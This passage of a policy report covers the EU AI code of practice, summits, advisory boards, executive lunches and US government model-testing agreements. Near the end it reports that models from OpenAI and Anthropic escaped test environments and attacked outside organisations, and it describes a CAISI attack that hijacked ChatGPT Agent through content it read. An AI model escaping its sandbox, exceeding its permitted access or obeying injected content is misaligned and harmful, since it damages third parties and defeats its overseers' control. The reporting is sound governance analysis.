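Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity, and making sure its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. This puts safety back on the official agenda, though as half of a theme that could cover almost any topic.

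The Swiss government says it will bring together governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society. Before the summit, a series of events called Road to Geneva will include consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society groups. Some consultation has already taken place at an invitation-only roundtable in April 2026, which two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate. The findings are in GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of the preparations.

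The official plans published in August 2026 name no labs and set no conditions for inviting them. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) promises that sponsors will have no influence on the summit's direction, agenda or political outcomes. The usage statistics promised in New Delhi are due by the time the summit opens, so the Swiss could easily check which companies have published them.

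## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

A company that broke its White House or Seoul promises risked little more than bad publicity. The European Union's code of practice is also voluntary, but it is backed by the AI Act, a law that applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, whether or not it has signed the code. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on these models and to make them withdraw a model.

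A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Commission's rule of thumb is that training such a model takes more than 10²³ calculations, according to PPC Land (2025). If training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that the model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

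The European Commission says the code describes one way to obey these rules and adds no duties of its own. Companies therefore have the same legal duties whether or not they sign, so signing should change their behaviour less than a promise with no law behind it might. Signing does change how a company deals with the regulator.

### What a signature is worth

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. In the copyright chapter, companies promise a policy that complies with EU copyright law. They must, for example, help authors and publishers find out which web crawlers gather training data and whether those crawlers follow robots.txt, a file in which website owners list what crawlers should not visit. The safety and security chapter is for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, and covers dangers such as cyberattacks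 and loss of human control.

The table compares the positions of signatories and other companies. It draws on guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published a week after the code, and on the Commission's answers to companies' questions.

| | Signatory | Other company |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Same | Same |
| Showing compliance | Follows the code | Chooses its own method and explains it, for instance by comparing it with the code point by point |
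| Supervision | Mainly checks on whether it keeps to the code | Possibly more requests for information and for access to its models |
| First year, to August 2026 | Treated as acting in good faith if it fell short | No such assurance |
| Fines | Possibly lower, if it carried out the code's commitments | No reduction under the code |

The main benefit of signing is less paperwork. The good-faith year was less valuable than it sounds, because the Commission could not fine anyone before August 2026. It could still matter if the Commission later looks into what a company did during that year.

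Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the law. The code is a stopgap until Europe has formal technical standards for general-purpose AI models. A company that meets those standards will be legally presumed to comply, but signing the code doesn't give it that presumption.

Companies sign the code by filling in a form and don't have to pass an audit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that they can withdraw at any time. In the terms Potoski and Prakash use for environmental clubs, joining requires little, but the Commission has a "sword" (a means of enforcement) that the hosts of the Seoul summit lacked.

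### Who could influence the text

Any provider can sign the code, so the Commission did not choose the signatories, but it did choose whom to listen to most closely during drafting. Thirteen independent experts led the work as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session online in September 2024. By the end, the Commission counted over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

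Companies that make general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs. The first was on 23 October 2024, about two weeks before the first draft of the code was due. The European Commission explained in its announcement, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), that these companies are the code's main addressees.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the process and published their findings in April 2025. They interviewed insiders, many of them anonymous, and obtained confidential lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes two very different levels of access. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, were invited to the provider workshops. They made up nearly half of those invited, who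 also included some European developers, such as Mistral.

About 350 other organisations were limited to the general meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, normally considered the top ten. During meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-speech organisation, said officials told the groups then that only minor changes were possible.

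Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of separate workshops. Its original explanation is more convincing, because the companies have to apply the code and know what is technically possible. This justifies consulting them, but not withholding information from the other participants. The Commission had promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants, but the campaigners' sources said that it never did.

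Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was more sympathetic and called the arrangement a possible compromise. The AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. Another, the think tank CEPS, had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. The two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). Insiders said the consultants arranged meetings and summarised written comments, which gave them some influence over what the drafters read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be a political problem.

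### A change that Google and Microsoft wanted

The clearest example of a change that companies asked for concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that companies with the most advanced models would always have to look for and reduce. Google and Microsoft each argued, in identical words, that it should be optional. The third draft made it optional, requiring companies to check for it only if they could reasonably foresee it and if it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

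The text moved in the direction the two companies wanted, but this doesn't prove that they caused the change, since the drafters may have had their own reasons or heard the same argument from others. The copyright chapter changed in a similar way. A duty to check the copyright status of datasets bought or borrowed from others became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them.

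The change on discrimination may matter less than the campaigners feared, because the Act itself is broader than the code. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still listed threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address.

The companies' strongest bargaining tool was their signature. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion piece published in June, that some people in the EU had come to judge the code's success by how many big American companies signed it. This let the companies ask for concessions by threatening not to sign. They also say the Commission showed a late version of the text only to a few leading American companies. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior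 post at the Commission, and Oueslati works on European AI policy at a think tank, so both know the process well, but they were arguing for a stricter code.

Unlike the government in the two-lab example, the Commission also wanted something from the labs, which makes it hard for a host to insist on strict terms. A civil society representative told the campaigners that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke". The concessions had mixed results. Google signed after casting doubt on whether it would take part, but Meta, which had demanded significant changes, did not sign.

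### The list of signatories

The list began with 26 companies in the summer of 2025 and reached 29 by February 2026, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). It has since become shorter. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code:

- **Large American companies and labs:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow
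- **European developers:** Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral and Pleias
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Bria AI, Cohere, Open Hippo and WRITER

It also mentioned xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter.

Eight companies on the European Commission's list of 17 April were no longer on it by 1 August, the day before enforcement began: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The Commission's page gives no explanation. None of them is a well-known developer, and some may have concluded that they don't make a general-purpose model in the legal sense. Or they may have wanted to appear on a list with Google and OpenAI, and lost interest once someone might check what they did. Either way, one could infer little about a company from its presence on the list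 in early 2026.

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum except Meta signed the code. Mistral and IBM also signed, although neither had published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. They may have signed because the law applies to them anyway, or because signing meant lighter paperwork. The safety chapter affects them in practice only if they make a model that poses systemic risk.

### The companies that refused

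According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta announced in February 2025, months before the code was finished, that it would not sign. In a lobbying paper that the campaigners obtained, it called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU. It refused again in July 2025, saying the finished code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Nemitz and Oueslati think that American companies also refused to show support for the US government, which opposed European digital rules. Meta's early announcement fits that explanation, though a company might also refuse early to get a weaker text.

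There is no public evidence that Meta has suffered much for refusing to sign the code. It has to explain its own method of compliance and may get more questions from the AI Office, but the Commission doesn't publish who receives them. Nemitz and Oueslati predicted that American courts could treat failure to follow the code as negligence, which would be far more expensive, but this is still only a prediction.

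xAI objected mainly to the copyright chapter, which it called overreach when it announced its decision in July 2025. It also said that other parts of the code would harm innovation. By leaving out two chapters, it gave up their benefits and has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Its signature on the safety chapter is weak evidence of careful practice, since it dropped the thresholds from its own safety framework a month later.

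None of the main Chinese labs has signed. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those missing, and they have not explained why. The code offers a simpler way to meet the documentation rules, but this may have mattered less to them, because a company that gives its model away under a truly open licence is exempt from most of those rules unless the model poses systemic risk. They may also have had political reasons to avoid closer contact with a European regulator. Their absence leaves a gap in the code, because anyone in Europe can download their models, which many American companies also use.

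### How the rules affect small companies

The rules depend mostly on the model, not on the company's size. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to a small company that trains a modest model, but the safety chapter does not. If the company only adapts someone else's model, and its changes are large enough to make it a provider in its own right, it has to document only those changes.

Small companies that publish open models are also exempt from writing technical documentation for the regulator or for the businesses that use their models, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. But a company loses the exemption if it offers a model free to researchers and charges commercial users, which is a natural way for a startup to earn money. It also loses the exemption if its licence requires very large users to ask for permission, as Meta's licence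 for its Llama models did.

The rules are harder on small companies that want to compete at the frontier. If Mistral trains a model above the 10²⁵ threshold, it has the same basic duties as Google and far fewer people to carry them out. The maximum fine is also larger relative to sales for small companies. It is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount applies to any company with sales below €500 million. For a startup with annual sales of €10 million, the maximum would be one and a half times that amount. The Commission would probably fine such a company much less, but an investor may still worry about the maximum.

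The lobbying suggests that the incumbents didn't see this as a way to raise their rivals' costs. Google, Microsoft and Meta all asked for weaker rules, whereas a company that expected strict rules to hurt its competitors more than itself would have asked for stricter ones. There is also a little evidence that small companies were coping. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information. Most of the large Western providers had signed the code by then, so signing had evidently not made them eager to share information.

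The large companies' advantage lies more in access, because they had enough staff to attend every workshop and comment on every draft, often at short notice. One nonprofit employee told the campaigners that the big companies' policy teams had more people than all the civil society organisations combined. A startup with ten engineers would also have struggled to keep up.

### The Signatory Taskforce

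Signing also gives companies a say in how the AI Office applies the code. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, first met on 30 January 2026. Its members discuss what particular commitments mean in practice. These discussions matter more than they might in a voluntary scheme, because the AI Office will later judge the same companies by its reading of the code.

At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the members discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' safety frameworks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These clauses bear directly on racing because they let a company relax its own limits if a competitor has already released a model that may be unsafe, on the grounds that one more such model adds little danger. OpenAI added a marginal-risk clause to its framework in April 2025.

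This reasoning is sound for a single company but dangerous when the whole industry follows it. A lab is most tempted to cut corners when its rival has already done so, as in the two-lab example, and a marginal-risk clause removes the lab's own limits at that point. If every lab has such a clause, a single careless release could loosen the limits of all of them.

The AI Office told the companies they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. This is one of the few times an outside institution has discussed a specific cause of racing with several competitors together. It is too early to say whether the companies will change their frameworks. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the code, although a release by any of them could trigger another company's clause.

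### The first investigations

The AI Office began using its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Such requests are a preliminary step and don't imply that a company has broken the law. The office had limited staff for this work. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

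Some leading developers did not receive the questions about security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that officials had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company with informal access to the regulator can therefore avoid formal demands. Virkkunen did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether they had signed the code.

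In July 2026, OpenAI, a signatory, disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic, also a signatory, disclosed the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews, the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

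Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, and Reuters repeated, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they could begin in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies.

The legal dispute is over whether the AI Act's exemption for research covers the two incidents. Some lawyers argue that it does, because both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risks. The Commission's 2025 guidelines help its case somewhat, since they include cyberattacks among the serious incidents that providers of the most advanced models must report. But guidelines can't extend a law, so the Commission would have to show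 that the Act itself covers a test once the model has started attacking outside organisations.

Signing the code has not protected OpenAI or Anthropic from scrutiny, which counts against the suspicion that signatories would be treated leniently. It hasn't obviously helped them compared with Meta either, since Borak mentions hacking incidents that involved Meta's models too, but the reports of planned investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The incidents involving Meta's models may have been less serious, or the Commission may know less about them. If companies come to believe that disclosing an accident leads to an investigation while staying quiet doesn't, they will have a reason to disclose less.

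A fine would show more clearly how much signing the code helps a company. The Commission can reduce a signatory's fine only for commitments that the company has carried out. The safety chapter includes commitments on security and risk assessment, and a company whose model escaped from a test and attacked others may struggle to prove that it kept them.

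## Advisory boards and leaders' lunches, 2024 to 2026

A company that signs the EU's code at least accepts some terms, even if it can leave at any time. Governments also let a lab's chief executive advise a department or have lunch with a president without requiring the lab to promise anything about safety. Three advisory boards and two lunches offered this kind of access between 2023 and 2026.

### The Homeland Security board

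On 26 April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed 22 people to an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden had told the department to create the board, which would advise on the safe use of AI in power grids, airlines, pipelines and other critical infrastructure.

Eight members ran companies that build AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, IBM, Adobe and Nvidia. The heads of AMD, Cisco, Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the defence company Northrop Grumman also joined. The other nine were three public officials, including the governor of Maryland, and six people from universities, think tanks, civil rights groups and AI auditing.

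Alejandro Mayorkas, the Homeland Security secretary, told reporters that he had deliberately left out social media companies. This explains why Meta and Musk's X were missing, but the exclusion was based on their line of business, not on how carefully they built AI. Mayorkas also applied it loosely, since Google owns YouTube and Microsoft owns LinkedIn. A choice based on safety would probably have looked different. In the later study of the White House commitments, Meta did as well as Amazon and far better than Adobe, both of which had seats.

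In November 2024 the board published its main product, a framework that divided responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It advised developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to support independent assessment of the riskier models. Following this advice was voluntary, even for a company whose chief executive had helped to write it.

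Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the department's new leadership ended the terms of all its advisory committee members. The board had lasted less than nine months, so any advantage its members gained over Meta or xAI can't have come from a long period of privileged access.

### The UN body and the president's council

The United Nations chose a much smaller share of its advisers from industry. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI with 39 members, who served in a personal capacity. Google's James Manyika was one of its two chairs, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Sony and Hugging Face each had an employee on it. Most of the other members were academics, officials and campaigners from around the world. They included Abeba Birhane, a strong critic of the industry who later co-wrote *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*.

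Anthropic had no employee on the UN body, although one of its early investors, Jaan Tallinn, was a member. China had two academics on the body and no company representatives. The body's final report, in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. This result is more lasting than the Homeland Security board's, but it took nearly two years and placed no demands on the labs.

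In March 2026 Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises on science policy in general. Almost all were business people. They included Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and executives or founders from Oracle, Dell and AMD. The physicist John Martinis was the only member known mainly for scientific research.

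| Body | Developers represented | Prominent developers missing |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security board, 2024 | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | Meta, xAI |
| UN advisory body, 2023–24 | Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony | Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, all Chinese companies |
| US science council, 2026 | Google, Meta, Nvidia | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |

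Only Google was on all three. OpenAI was on two and Anthropic was on one, and these were the two highest scorers in the study of the White House commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were all missing from the science council. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in the same month, which might explain its absence, but OpenAI and Microsoft had no such quarrel with the government. There is no public sign that either the UN or the White House rejected a company because of its safety record.

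### The lunch at Évian

The theme of the G7 lunch in Évian on 17 June 2026 was "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence". The French presidency chose the guests, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026) reported that its list included the heads of all three labs. That report appeared early on 12 June, and the US government restricted Anthropic's models later that day, so France almost certainly did not invite the company's Dario Amodei in response to the restrictions. Seating him beside President Macron may still have been a gesture in response.

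A Reuters report by Rose names eleven of the executives, and Chan adds the head of Italy's Domyn. The twelve companies are:

- **American:** Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Salesforce
- **British:** Google DeepMind, which Google owns, and Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters
- **From other G7 countries:** Black Forest Labs (Germany), Cohere (Canada), Domyn (Italy), Mistral (France) and Sakana AI (Japan)
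- **Indian:** Sarvam AI

Size explains only some of these choices. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the largest developers in the world, but Domyn and Black Forest Labs are tiny next to Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which are on neither list. (Rose's list is not exhaustive, so some of them may have been there.)

Nationality better explains the smaller companies' presence. Europe and Canada were worried about relying on American AI, and the order against Anthropic had just cut off foreign users. Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE told Chan that losing access to advanced models could leave countries "in an extremely vulnerable position". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". A lunch with only American labs would have drawn attention to the dependence these governments wanted to reduce.

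The leader of Sarvam's home country was also at the summit. *India AI firm joins G7 tech talks in France* (IANS, 2026) says Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar joined a "select group" of technology leaders, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, is on the official list of participants (G7 Research Group, *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch*, 2026). But that list also includes the leaders of Brazil, Egypt, Kenya, Qatar, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, and none of the twelve companies is from those countries.

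Safety explains the guest list poorly. Naver of South Korea and G42 of the Emirates had both published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but neither is among the twelve known guests. Mistral is, though it had published no framework by the end of 2025. Six of the twelve had never signed the Seoul commitments. Some of those six don't build frontier models and had little reason to sign, but a host that cared most about safety would hardly have chosen this group. The best explanation is that France invited the leading labs for their technology and the smaller ones for their nationality. That doesn't account for Salesforce, an American business software company whose chief executive sat on Macron's other side.

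The lunch produced very few concrete results. Behram saw some movement, "however vague", towards a framework for governing AI, but also differences between the United States and the European Union. He noted that the summit's communiqués concentrated on energy security. According to Rose, the leaders also planned to discuss a declaration on protecting children online, but that isn't a rule about how labs build or test their models.

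The labs got more out of the day. Axios reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman met one-to-one with many of the leaders, who repeatedly told him they wanted AI companies as dependable partners. Altman, Amodei and Meta's Alexandr Wang each posed for photographs with Macron, in a chair normally used by a president or prime minister. For a company that hopes to sell to governments, an hour of such contact could be worth much more than the average official meeting in the share-price studies.

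### The lunch in Washington

On 29 September 2026, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson hosted a lunch for AI executives at the White House. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) counts 31 people who had accepted, made up of 29 named guests and the two hosts.

| Group | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 7 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now owns xAI |
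| Chip makers | 4 | AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia |
| Software and security companies | 5 | Exiger, Palantir (two people), Palo Alto Networks, ServiceNow |
| Investors | 3 | Altimeter, Craft Ventures, Social Capital |
| Government | 12 | Trump, Johnson, Vice President JD Vance and nine officials |

The developers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum plus Musk. Everyone from outside government was an executive, founder or investor. The list has no university researchers, unions, consumer groups, independent evaluators or small AI developers. Johnson is the only member of Congress on it, and there are no state officials, although 23 states had recently urged Congress to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). Leaving these groups out was a choice, since the Homeland Security board had included people from several of them.

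A poor safety record didn't keep anyone away from the lunch. The weekend before, the news was full of reports that AI agents had broken into outside systems, including public ones. Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, still predicted that the visiting executives were "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded". OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns on the Monday, and its president, Greg Brockman, came to lunch on the Tuesday. Even if OpenAI deserved credit for the halt, the lunch is unlikely to have been a reward for it or the cause of it, because OpenAI had long been a regular guest and announced the halt before the lunch.

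Good relations with the president mattered more. Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration for much of the year, but Amodei had dinner with Trump two days before the lunch. Executives from most of the other developers had attended the state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping on 24 September.

### The accord that followed

Unlike the lunch at Évian, the one in Washington led to promises. That evening Trump published a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".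 It is another voluntary commitment, and the companies were already taking or had promised some of its steps.

Companies could attend the lunch without signing the accord, as Microsoft and Amazon did, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The two companies may have objected to the text or needed more time. Either way, the White House gave companies recognition first and then collected promises from those willing to make them, as it had in 2023.

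Zuckerberg, one of the guests, apparently wrote the terms. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that he began thinking about the pact at the dinner for Xi. Stan, also relying on reports, writes that he pitched the idea there and then drafted it. Zuckerberg gave the credit to the leaders as a group. If the reports are right, the pact went from an idea at the dinner to a document signed by the president in five days. The EU's code, which Meta refused to sign, took about ten months.

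This is unusually direct evidence of agenda-setting, the kind of influence that the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned most often. That influence also affected the accord's substance. Before the lunch, the developers disagreed about whether to slow down together. Amodei was among the most outspoken supporters, while Zuckerberg said each lab had "the responsibility and incentive" to train at a safe pace. The accord starts from Zuckerberg's position, with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

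That principle is sound if a careless lab suffers most of the harm from its own accidents, but it fails in a race like the two-lab example. Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", but none of the accord's reported steps lets one lab check or penalise another.

Earlier that day, Senator Mark Warner had asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI safety board with enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Because Warner had asked for unanimous consent, Senator Ted Cruz's objection was enough to block the bill. Cruz said it gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department. The accord wasn't public yet, so it can't have caused that defeat, but opponents of regulation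 could cite it afterwards. Johnson presented the industry's principles to reporters and did not commit to any legislation.

The accord set no deadlines at first. The administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, later agreed deadlines with the companies, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

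This is more follow-up than the 2023 commitments got, and anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. The value of the audit is harder to judge. The companies have no deadline for completing one, and each chooses and pays its own auditor, who reports only to a committee of the company's board. An audit separates Careful labs from Fast ones only if Fast labs find it hard to pass, and an auditor hired on these terms may be easy to satisfy.

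### Advisers or partners?

People who object to these meetings usually worry that companies will become partners in regulation instead of subjects of it, though they don't mind officials talking to companies. Behram noted this shift at Évian without criticising it. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at the expense of their share price. A lunch provides none of the things that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues would be needed to reduce the risks: legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

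Defenders reply that governments can't make sensible rules for a technology they don't understand, and that the people who understand it best work for the labs. This is a serious argument, because only a lab knows what its unreleased models can do. Bloomberg reported that the leaders at Évian wanted to learn about the technology and the threats ahead. Senator Thom Tillis saw the Washington lunch as a first step towards "some sort of a certification", perhaps like the international standards for quality management. Those standards are closely related to ISO 14001, the environmental standard that seems to have improved its members' behaviour. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also called the accord "in many ways a positive step", but thought it left questions open.

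Executives don't always use their access to ask for less regulation. Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." An analysis from the G7 Research Group described the session at Évian as a chance for executives to tell Trump what they could not achieve on their own. The labs also disagree with one another, so a host who invites several will hear more than one opinion.

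The need for information justifies asking the labs questions, but not asking only the labs, and a lunch is a poor way to ask. Évian's official list has 20 leaders and heads of international bodies, and at least 12 executives joined them. With equal speaking time, even a two-hour meal would have given each person less than four minutes. Executives at a lunch can also choose what to mention. Officials would learn more from reports of safety incidents, which Warner's bill would have required, or from the government's own tests of new models.

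The advisory boards show that hosts can get technical advice without excluding everyone else. The Homeland Security board included civil rights leaders alongside Altman and Amodei, and the UN's board included critics of the industry. Neither board had much power over the labs, and both worked more slowly than the leaders' lunches. Speed helps when models change every few months, but in Washington it came from letting the regulated companies write the first draft.

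That draft could matter more later because, according to the accord, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. If Congress applied the same steps to every developer, it would raise costs far more for small rivals than for the six signatories, which would already comply. Limiting the law to the most powerful models would mostly avoid this, but no small developers were at the lunch to ask for that limit.

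## US government testing agreements and the dispute with Anthropic

At a lunch, officials learn only what executives choose to tell them, but testers can examine a model for themselves. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, houses the institute.)

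Two years later, the government had testing agreements with at least five labs. The government had also blacklisted Anthropic, made the company withdraw two models, and asked OpenAI to limit a launch.

### Who signed

NIST gave no reason for starting with OpenAI and Anthropic, although 16 companies had by then accepted the White House's voluntary commitments. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers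 could see what a model could do.

Neither announcement names Amazon or Meta. xAI got an agreement nine months after it dropped the capability thresholds from its safety framework, so CAISI evidently did not require a good safety record. That makes sense for a testing programme, because the public gains more from testing a careless lab than a careful one. But an agreement with CAISI is therefore not evidence that a lab is careful.

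### The first tests

The American institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. Both rounds covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The Claude tests also covered how well the model's safeguards worked. The institutes shared their findings with each company before the release.

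On multiple-choice questions about practical biology, Claude did much worse than human experts at everything except reading tables of data. With software tools, it beat the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, a skill that could help someone develop a medicine or a weapon.

The results were mixed. The table compares o1 with the best of four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using figures from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

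| Test | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models (US) | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 57% | 58% |

The version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble using tools, so a better-adjusted version might have scored higher. Some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

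These tests had no pass mark. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn readers of their technical report on Claude not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe to release. The institutes had limited time with the model and expected users to find better ways around its safeguards. A lab that rushed its own safety work could go through this testing almost as easily as one that took its time. The agreements improved on the testing plan made at Bletchley because the government got access to models before release and published some of its findings. Under the Bletchley plan, most major developers were slow to hand over their models.

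### Flaws that testers found

Later work went beyond measuring models. In July 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker, but CAISI then combined them with a trick that hijacks an AI agent through the material it reads. The full attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

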